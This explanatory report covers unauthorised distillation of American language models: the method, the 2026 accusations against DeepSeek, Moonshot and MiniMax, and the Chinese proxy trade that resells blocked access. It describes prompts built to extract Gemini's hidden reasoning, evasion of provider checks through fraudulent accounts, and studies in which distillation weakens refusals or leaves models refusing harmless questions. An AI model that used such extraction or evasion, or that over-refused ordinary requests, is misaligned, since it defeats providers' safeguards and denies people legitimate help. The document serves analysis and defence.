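# Unauthorised distillation of American AI models and the partnerships between government and companies to prevent it

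## How a model's abilities are copied through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The teacher is usually larger or more capable, and the student acquires some of its abilities. AI companies routinely distil their own models. A dispute over distilling other companies' models intensified in February 2026, when American companies published detailed accusations that Chinese developers were distilling American models on a large scale through disguised accounts. In April the White House made a similar accusation in a memorandum.

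The models in dispute are large language models, which write text one piece, or token, at a time. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The computation depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Customers of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude never receive its weights. Their software sends a request through an interface, the API, and gets text back, so anyone who distils the model from outside has to work with that text.

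### Probabilities as teaching material

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google on recognising images and speech. Averaging the predictions of ten networks gives better results than relying on one, but running ten networks for every user takes too much computing power, so they wanted a single small network that would do the work of the ten.

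They trained the small network on the probabilities that the large model computes, including the probabilities of wrong answers. Given a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities hold a large part of what the classifier has learned about how things resemble one another, which the label "BMW" alone leaves out.

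Hinton and his co-authors first tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test, and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they adjusted one setting to correct its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network had assigned to pictures of other digits.

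A confident teacher poses a difficulty here, because it may give a wrong answer a probability of one in a million, which is too little to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened the probabilities. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible answers $j$, so the probabilities add up to one. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher $T$ makes the probabilities more even. At $T = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The digit experiment used a temperature of 20. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to 1 afterwards.

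### What disappears when only the text is visible

A language model makes the same kind of choice as a digit classifier, among many thousands of tokens and again at every position of its answer. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the student's error. If the developer can read the teacher's probabilities, the loss to use is the matching loss:

$$L_{\text{match}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

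Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is an answer to it, $t$ is a position in that answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that position. $V$ is the vocabulary and $v$ is a token in it. The teacher gives $v$ the probability $p$ and the student gives it $q_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, the only quantity that training changes. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, write the loss as an average of $\log p - \log q_\theta$ over the teacher's answers. The extra term $\log p$ does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not affect what the student learns.

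A developer who has only the teacher's text uses the text loss:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $y_t$ is the token that the teacher wrote at position $t$. The teacher's probabilities no longer appear in the formula. This version comes from Kim and Rush's work on machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). Their teacher translated the training sentences, and their student then trained on those translations as if a human had written them. Ideally, the student would have matched the teacher's probabilities over all possible translations of a sentence. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) explains that nobody can list them all, so the method uses a single likely one.

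Suppose that a request ends with "She poured the tea into a" and that only three tokens can follow: "cup", "mug" and "glass". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and writes "cup". The untrained student gives each a probability of one third. At temperature 1, training changes each token's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

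| Token | Teacher's probability | Push with the matching loss | Push with the text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.7 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| mug | 0.2 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| glass | 0.1 | −0.23 | −0.33 |

The matching loss teaches the student that tea is more likely to be in a mug than a glass, while the text loss treats "mug" and "glass" as equally wrong. The text loss also doesn't show whether the student's probabilities for those two words are right. If one student has the teacher's exact probabilities and another gives 0.7 to "cup", 0.01 to "mug" and 0.29 to "glass", the text loss is 0.36 for both, but the matching loss is 0.80 for the first and 1.29 for the second. If training on this one answer continues, the text loss keeps falling until the student gives "cup" a probability of 1, even though the teacher gave it only 0.7.

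In principle, the developer could fix this by repeating the same request. Over a hundred repetitions, the teacher would write "cup" about seventy times and "mug" about twenty, and the student could learn the proportions. But in an answer of several hundred tokens, each token follows a different run of text, and most of those runs never recur when the request is repeated. The developer can instead collect a great many different answers, so that the student sees tea poured into mugs elsewhere in the data. This is one reason why copying a model through its text takes so many answers.

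Losing the probabilities hardly matters for some abilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and then had them respond to unrelated everyday requests. Training on those responses raised students' average score on a GPQA test from 26.25% to 31.06%, and the average was the same whether the students matched probabilities or imitated text. A control student, trained on the text of a teacher that had not been trained on GPQA questions, gained nothing. The models were small and the gain was about ten questions out of 198, so the exact tie may be luck, but imitating text was clearly enough to transfer the knowledge.

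As practice has changed, the word "distillation" has come to cover more than training one model to match another's probabilities. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, told senators that it now often just means prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, by the lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026), also includes using a strong model to judge a weaker one's work. The breadth of the term causes some confusion in the policy debate, since a count of "distillation" requests may cover quite different activities.

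### Four uses of a teacher

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then refines the model, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that wants firm action against Chinese distillation. Its paper *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies four ways a stronger model can contribute to another model's training.

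In the simplest method, a developer chooses a skill, collects requests that exercise it (or has the teacher invent them), and trains the student on the requests and the teacher's answers, using the text loss. The choice of requests determines which abilities the student acquires. Jiang (2026) ran a minimal version in *DistillGuard*, collecting one answer to each of 10,000 requests in mathematics, programming and general conversation, then fine-tuning the student on them in three passes. Developers can use such data in pre-training, which calls for quantity, or in supervised fine-tuning, where quality matters more. Vicuna and Stanford's Alpaca, both from 2023, were early projects to show that a small open model could gain considerable ability from a commercial model's outputs, and they made the method popular among researchers with little money.

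A teacher can also supply reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Developers value these because a full derivation adds hundreds of terms to the text loss, each correcting the student at a particular step, while a bare answer of "42" adds only one or two. When Jiang removed the working from the teacher's answers, the student scored 31.4% on 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% when the working was included. The student's programming did not get worse, probably because a finished program already shows the reasoning behind it. The teacher and student came from the same family of models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other pairs.

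Developers use reasoning traces mainly for supervised fine-tuning, though CNAS notes that they can also use them in pre-training. Many American companies now hide their models' traces to prevent these uses. Sources disagree about how well this works. CNAS says that cleverly worded requests can still trick models into revealing their reasoning, while Sokhansanj sees no evidence that anyone has obtained full hidden chains of reasoning.

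Developers can also use a teacher model to clean their training data, though this use attracts less attention. The teacher reads through the data and marks duplicates, errors and junk for removal. It can filter out low-quality text in bulk before pre-training and catch subtle faults in example solutions before supervised fine-tuning. The student benefits from the teacher's judgement about which of the developer's existing examples to keep, even if it never trains on text the teacher wrote.

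The remaining use of the teacher model is to grade the student's work in reinforcement learning. The student attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the strategies behind high scores more likely. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but checking that a student has translated a whole body of software into another programming language, with every interconnected feature intact, takes a very capable grader. A developer without one may use a rival's model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly used Claude in this way, according to Just Security. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it may find solutions that the teacher would not have written, which imitation alone does not encourage.

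CNAS argues that the gains from distillation compound. A student model that has learned from good examples solves more problems during reinforcement learning, so it can learn from harder ones and then produce better pre-training data for the next generation. This mechanism is plausible, and developers rely on the same cycle with their own models, but we can't infer from it how much a developer gains by distilling someone else's model.

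### Why none of this needs the weights

The only weights in the formulas are the student's, $\theta$. The teacher supplies only probabilities or text. A grade or a verdict on a data set contains even less information. The student may differ from the teacher in size and design and come from a different company. The teacher remains what engineers call a black box to the student's developer, who can send requests and receive answers but cannot see how the teacher produces them.

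Unlike distillation, stealing a model requires getting into the company's systems, or recruiting someone who works there, and taking the file of weights, which Toner puts at several terabytes for a leading model. The thief then has the model itself, with all its abilities, including those nobody thought to ask about, and can modify it as they please. They get it without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Distillation yields much less. Toner told the senators that it cannot take a model wholesale. It lets a developer speed up or skip parts of a larger training effort, which the developer must still be able to run.

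American companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity and on programmes against disloyal insiders, but CNAS points out that these measures do nothing against someone who never tries to reach the weights. Distillation uses the service that the company sells. Toner therefore classes it with other misuse of commercial models, such as fraud or help with cyberattacks, which companies try to detect among their customers. Sokhansanj objects to the word "theft" for much the same reason, though whether the conduct breaks American law is a separate question.

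### What the student does not inherit

As safeguards, companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, and run separate filters that screen requests and answers. A student model cannot acquire the filters by imitation because they are separate programs that run alongside the original model. It could in principle learn the refusals, which are part of the original model's behaviour, but often it does not.

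One reason is that the training data rarely contain refusals. A developer who wants mathematical or programming skill collects successful answers to questions about mathematics or programming, and the text loss counts only what is in that collection. The experiment by Mansurov and colleagues isolates this effect. Besides the science teachers, they built teachers that refused any request containing certain trigger words, and trained students on answers to ordinary requests. Students that matched the teachers' probabilities went on to refuse 57.5% of the triggered requests on average, while students that imitated text refused about 1%, hardly more than before training. These figures do not transfer directly to real safeguards, which respond to the meaning of a request rather than to artificial triggers. But real refusals also appear only under conditions that the collected answers seldom contain,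 and that seems to be the feature that matters.

Further training can also weaken a student's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. Budathoki and colleagues used harmless instructions to distil larger models into small ones that had working safeguards. One Llama student's compliance with harmful requests rose from 12.18% to 39.75% on a test called HarmBench, but only from 2.98% to 4.99% on another, AdvBench. The format of the training examples also made a big difference. A Qwen student's compliance on HarmBench rose from 17.69% to 30.81% when the examples included the special markers that set off the turns of a chat, but barely changed without them. These students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders normally cannot do. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) tested a medical model trained to imitate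 the text of its teacher's harmless answers. This student gave unsafe responses to 86% of adversarial requests, compared with 66% for its teacher and 46% for the model it started from. The comparison with the starting model is more informative, because a teacher that fails two times in three has few safeguards to pass on.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a smaller loss of safety in the student models that DeepSeek had distilled from its own R1 model and published. They identified risky content correctly 74.00% of the time, only 2.17 percentage points less often than the models they started from. Extra safety training then raised the figure to 83.12%, above the starting point. This suggests that a developer who wants safeguards can restore them, although the test measured whether models recognise dangerous content, not whether they refuse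 to produce it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found the opposite problem. Distilled models still refused requests but had become worse at judging when to do so, refusing 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with about half a percent for ordinary models.

A model's answers can pass on its inclinations as well as its skills. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one teacher model, one inclined to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of its task and one inclined to avoid it. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the student models trained only on correct answers, which included no harmful requests or refusals. In simulated business decisions, a student from another company's family of models avoided the harmful option 52% of the time when trained on the cautious teacher's answers and 28% when trained on the other's. The effect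 was weaker with a second pair of teachers, and the choice of teacher made no consistent difference on tests of plain refusal.

The evidence suggests that distillation does not automatically pass on a model's refusals, and that training on harmless answers can weaken the refusals the student already has. But the result depends heavily on the models, the format and what the developer does next, so "distillation strips out the safeguards" is too strong as a general rule. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones at issue between the United States and China.

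### Ordinary practice and the unauthorised kind

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast and cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Black Forest Labs distilled its image generators into smaller models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI has sold business customers tools for distilling its models into versions of their own. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation for its open model Olmo 3, and Alibaba and Google used it for the smaller versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies by name, describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method.

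Companies also distil their competitors' models. On April 30, 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged under oath, in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman, that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) described the practice as common but less and less accepted. Musk has an interest in presenting his company's conduct as normal, and one witness cannot establish how widespread the practice is. Still, his admission makes it hard to argue that only Chinese developers distil their rivals' models.

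Whether distillation is unauthorised depends on how the developer gets access to the model and for what purpose. Providers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and some providers do not serve certain countries at all. Developers distil without authorisation if they break those terms or get round the limits with false names, fraudulent accounts or resellers that hide the real customer. The companies call this a "distillation attack" and the White House calls it "adversarial distillation". According to Toner, academic researchers' use of commercial models is largely seen as legitimate so long as they are not trying to create a commercial competitor.

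Definitions of unauthorised distillation differ in whom they cover. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised access that serves a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. Because xAI is American, any distillation by xAI falls outside that definition. It could well fall within a definition based on breach of contract, since OpenAI's terms prohibit distillation. A definition based on nationality makes sense if the concern is Chinese military power, but a concern about free-riding on a competitor's investment gives no reason to exempt xAI.

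The technique is the same in either case, and Jiang notes that a provider cannot tell a request made for distillation from a legitimate one by looking at it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in remarks carried by Semafor that the company watches for users who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. These activities closely match the ways a teacher model is used in distillation, but a firm comparing chatbots before buying one also scores responses. To separate the two, a provider has to look beyond the text of the requests to who is sending them, how many they send and how many accounts they use.

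## The campaigns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed in February 2026

In February 2026 three American companies reported what they had found by examining their customers in this way. OpenAI sent a memorandum to a committee of Congress on February 12, and Google published a report the same day. Anthropic published its report on February 23, with separate figures for three Chinese developers. Toner calls it the most detailed of the three.

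### OpenAI's memorandum and Google's report

OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek for more than a year. In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on published tests. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon afterwards, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

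OpenAI sent the memorandum to the House Select Committee on China. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters story in The News, quotes two of its claims. OpenAI said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were reaching models through third-party routers that masked the source of their requests. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically for distillation. OpenAI could have observed the masked access in its own logs, but in the quoted passage it doesn't explain how it knew about the code or about requests to models other than its own.

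Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda, quoted more of the memorandum to the same committee in April. Mahmood (2026) wrote in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that OpenAI had seen behaviour consistent with distillation from several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and had traced other attempts to Russia. OpenAI described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" in which the copiers no longer just collected answers to train on, but also used OpenAI's models to filter their data and to rate a student model's work in place of people. Mahmood used Anthropic's figures for the scale of the activity.

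Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on the misuse of AI, mostly by hackers, describes a single distillation campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning trace, and the prompts were designed to make it reveal the full trace. One of them instructed the model to write its "thinking content" in the user's language. Google inferred from this, and from the breadth of the questions, that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google recognised the attempt while it was under way and says that it protected the traces.

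Google does not name a company or country behind this campaign in its report, and it attributes distillation attempts in general to researchers and private companies "globally". Elsewhere in the report, Google links hacking groups to China, Iran and North Korea, so it either could not tell who was behind the prompts or preferred not to say. Toner and Mahmood both told Congress that Google, like the other two companies, had reported distillation by Chinese firms, but Google's report does not identify any of the firms as Chinese.

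### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. If the accounts belonged to these developers, their use of Claude was unauthorised whatever they did with the answers, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The conclusion that their purpose was distillation requires a further inference.

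Anthropic says it identified each developer "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. An IP address identifies a connection to the internet, so investigators can check whether supposedly separate customers share one. Metadata includes when a request arrived and which account sent it. Infrastructure indicators are recurring features of the servers and software the sender uses. Outsiders can assess this method, but they cannot check its results because Anthropic has not published any of the evidence.

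DeepSeek is the best known of the three but had the fewest exchanges, over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, spreading requests over many accounts so that none carries too much traffic or attracts attention. The company then used metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

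Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. Others gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it step by step. This doesn't expose Claude's hidden reasoning trace, but it produces a plausible reconstruction that can be used for training, even though it may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer. A third group of requests asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

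Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges. The exchanges concentrated on agentic work, in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. They also covered coding, data analysis, image interpretation, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to recognise them as connected. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is stronger evidence of the company's involvement than a match with junior researchers would be, because senior staff are more likely to act with its approval. In a later phase, Moonshot turned to extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

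MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, more than three quarters of the total, and nearly all of them were about agentic coding and the coordination of tools. Besides metadata and infrastructure, Anthropic had evidence from outside its own logs, because the timing of the traffic matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the campaign from data collection to the launch.

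Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. Many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the day it is released, so the switch alone is weak evidence of distillation. But it suggests that MiniMax had automated its collection well enough to switch models within a day, and that it particularly wanted Claude's newest abilities.

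### Why the accounts have to be read together

Anthropic published a sample request that approximates those it saw. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might send such a request, but variations of this one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow skill.

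Most of the accounts would not have stood out by volume either. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a programmer with a coding agent could easily reach in ordinary work. Some accounts must have far exceeded that average, but a limit on each account's use would probably have missed much of the activity.

Suppose that one customer in a thousand sends a request built on the data-analyst template in a given week. Among 300 unrelated customers, the provider would expect at most one to send such a request. If 200 of the 300 do, and those 200 share a handful of payment cards, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The provider can see this only by comparing accounts, because each of the 200 looks the same as an honest customer who uses the template.

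The repetition may still have an innocent explanation. A firm that sells a data-analysis product may put the same instructions before every question its customers ask, and send them a million times. But such a firm has little reason to divide its requests among hundreds of accounts in different names. Its customers' questions will also depend on what their businesses happen to need, whereas a developer collecting training data wants to cover a skill evenly. Anthropic therefore looks for repetitive structure together with huge volume in a few areas and content that matches what is most valuable for training.

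Shared payments and synchronised timing are ambiguous evidence, because proxy services produce them too. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Coordination may therefore identify only the reseller. Investigators still need the content of the requests to show that some of them served distillation, and metadata to show whose they were. A mistake about either could add an ordinary Chinese programmer's work to MiniMax's total. This is most likely with coding requests, since an AI developer's own engineers may use Claude to write software as well as to produce training data. Anthropic has not explained how it separated these uses.

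### How much text the exchanges contained

Anthropic counted exchanges but gave no figures for tokens. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, estimated the number of tokens on the day of the disclosure in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for the 16 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax. The estimate left out DeepSeek, but the same assumption gives a figure for it.

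| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Tokens at 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion |

The data that DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1 gives a sense of the scale of these campaigns. It consisted of about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from DeepSeek's own models. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* assumed 8,000 tokens per example, or 6.4 billion in total. On these figures, DeepSeek took between a quarter and three fifths as many tokens from Claude as it had used to fine-tune R1, while MiniMax took 20 to 50 times the R1 total. Epoch AI's later *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) used about 5,000 tokens per example, which lowers the R1 total to 4 billion, almost the same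 as the upper estimate of what DeepSeek took from Claude. It also estimated that MiniMax took about 100 billion tokens, after rounding its exchanges down to 10 million.

Lambert judged that the amount of data Moonshot and MiniMax took could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times that amount would be very reasonable. In contrast, Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on the company's next large model, and guessed that a small team had made them without most of their colleagues knowing.

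However, a single average is a poor fit for these campaigns because the replies probably varied widely in length. When DeepSeek had Claude grade an answer, the useful part of the reply may have been a single number. A reworded political question takes perhaps a hundred tokens, and a reconstructed chain of reasoning may take thousands. If most of DeepSeek's requests were for grading, its total could be well below 1.5 billion tokens.

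MiniMax's average may include a lot of repeated text, because a model doing agentic work normally receives the history of the task again at every step. In a hypothetical coding task of 20 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, the first exchange would contain 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000. The exchanges would total 210,000 tokens, an average of 10,500 each, which is close to Lambert's lower assumption. But the task would contain only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. If all of MiniMax's traffic looked like this, its 13 million exchanges would amount to 650,000 tasks and 13 billion distinct tokens. That is twice the first estimate of R1's fine-tuning data, rather than 20 to 50 times. Anthropic does not define an exchange precisely enough to establish how much of the text was repeated. If it counted a whole task as one exchange, there could be as much distinct text as Lambert assumed.

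The number of tokens is also a poor measure of their value for training. According to Anthropic, developers sometimes use Claude to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. These tasks can be short, but Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a training set, especially prompts that come with a carefully designed environment for a model to work in. By contrast, a developer who uses a strong model to clean existing data may use many tokens and keep only a few for training.

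Even DeepSeek's small number of exchanges could matter for a particular skill. Jiang's 10,000 answers were enough to strongly affect a student model's mathematics. That student was much smaller than DeepSeek's model, so the result does not contradict Lambert, who was asking about a leading model's overall performance. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few for grading, because a full course of reinforcement learning may score millions of attempts. Lambert thinks DeepSeek more likely wanted the grades for a small experiment, or to start training its own grader.

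These figures cover only what Anthropic detected. DeepSeek may have used Claude less than the others did, or hidden its use better. It may also have relied on other American models; OpenAI's complaint was mainly about DeepSeek.

### Corroboration, interests and replies

The only accounts of the traffic come from the American companies, which compete with the firms they accuse. Interconnects notes that Chinese developers undercut them on price. Anthropic has also long supported export controls on advanced chips, and it argues in its disclosure that distillation strengthens the case for them. According to Anthropic, the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Its logs cannot establish this, because they record what the developers asked and received but not what they did with it. The timing of MiniMax's release comes closest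 to linking the traffic to a released model.

On the other hand, the disclosure was unflattering to Anthropic, which had to admit that some 24,000 fraudulent accounts had got past its checks. OpenAI and Anthropic also accused DeepSeek separately, within eleven days of each other. Their agreement is some evidence for the accusations, though weaker than if the companies had worked in isolation, because Anthropic says it drew on what industry partners had seen. The companies may have good reasons for withholding raw data, since publishing it would expose customers' messages and show evaders what to change. But Anthropic could have given the dates of the campaigns without either risk. It gave dates for a different campaign later in 2026, when a letter that Lawfare describes accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

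Outside experts have largely accepted the accusations. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told senators there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that public information did not show how much this helped them. She relied on the three companies' own reports, so her opinion is informed but does not independently confirm their claims.

Other evidence comes from the Chinese models. Mahmood notes that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. Analysts have also compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and Epoch AI reports that the results could suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch's author was unsure how much weight to give this, having heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models had trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The public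 web also contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model can pick up ChatGPT's habits from it without its developer ever sending OpenAI a request. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train R1's underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many of them.

Collecting web pages cannot explain the 150,000 requests to Claude that Anthropic reported. Neither DeepSeek nor its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, immediately responded when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memorandum, according to The News.

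## The resale market that gives blocked users access to American models

Anthropic says the developers it accused reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to a model by sending customers' requests through the services' own accounts. In China, these services are called transfer stations. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab mapped the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk and found that, besides AI laboratories, the services' customers included professors, students, programmers, companies and hobbyists who wanted to use American models for their own work (Qian, 2026).

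Blocked users turn to resellers mainly because the providers won't sell to them. Anthropic refuses to serve China, citing national security, and since September 2025 it has also refused any company more than half owned by firms based there. OpenAI blocks its API in China, and Google does not offer the Gemini API there. According to Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, there were still gaps in 2025, such as Microsoft's cloud, which served OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses from data centres abroad. The exclusion is largely the companies' own policy, although Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes it as a US government ban. The government did put export controls on two Anthropic models for a time, but Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026 that the government had lifted them.

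The Chinese government had explicitly banned only ChatGPT, though its national firewall also blocked the others. Transfer stations are illegal in China too, because AI services there must register and pass a security assessment. Qian found that small stations mostly operate undisturbed, while large ones run more risk.

In 2025, buyers complained that DeepSeek's free service was often overloaded and refused harmless questions. Many of those who bought access to Claude were computing students who valued its programming ability. Chinese models have improved greatly since then, but the trade has not faded. In October 2026, The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported that six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary Beijing office building were selling access to Claude and other models, according to someone who worked there. Price partly explains the trade's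 persistence, since transfer stations commonly charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, a discount of about 86%. Some customers might therefore prefer them even if Anthropic opened an office in Beijing.

### From the developer to the final user

CNAS traces the route from an American model to a Chinese AI developer through several kinds of company. The host is the company that runs the model and answers requests. It may be the model's developer, which sells access through its API, or a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which sells its customers access to other companies' models. When a business uses Claude through AWS, its request goes to AWS, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it.

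A routing service, such as OpenRouter, may sit between the customer and the host. It gives a software company one connection to many models, sends each request to the host with the best price or performance, and switches hosts when one fails. These services are useful and have many honest customers, but the host may see only the router's account and network address, and one customer's requests may be scattered over several hosts. Free programs such as LiteLLM do the same job on the customer's own machines. They don't hide the customer by themselves, but they leave investigators with no outside routing company to ask for records.

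A transfer station also forwards requests, but it is meant for people the provider has blocked. CNAS found that the software is freely available, that the servers are concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and that shops on Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao sell the access. Qian also describes the suppliers behind the stations, who deal in accounts, foreign phone numbers and means of payment. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so if a provider shuts down one station, the suppliers and customers remain and another station can quickly replace it.

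The business also operates outside China. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a proxy that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure. People used this access to make sexual deepfakes. Microsoft named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

### Who can see what

CNAS sorts the evidence that could expose a distillation campaign into four kinds of signal:

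- Prompt signals are the content of the requests and answers, such as thousands of requests for step-by-step reasoning.
- Identity signals include the account, its age, the payment card and the billing address.
- Network signals show where a request came from and whether that fits the customer's stated country.
- Behavioural signals appear over time, such as high volume, one template recurring across many accounts, or a sudden switch to a new model.

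The table applies CNAS's description of the chain to these signals.

| Who is looking | Prompts | Identity | Network | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host serving the user directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its own service |
| Host reached through a router or proxy | Yes | The intermediary's | The intermediary's | A fragment, mixed with other traffic |
| Developer whose model a cloud provider hosts | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
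| Routing service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, across hosts |
| Proxy that forwards requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own customers |

Even a proxy may not know who the final user is, because its customer may be another reseller. A merchant who only sells accounts sees very little of how they are used afterwards.

Prompts are the only information that always reaches the host, because a model has to read a request to answer it. A host may therefore recognise that somebody is collecting training data but be unable to discover who. The routing service is much better placed to identify the customer, but it earns money on every request and has no obligation to tell the host. OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose makers permit distillation. This helps customers who want to obey the rules, but it doesn't stop others because customers have to switch it on themselves.

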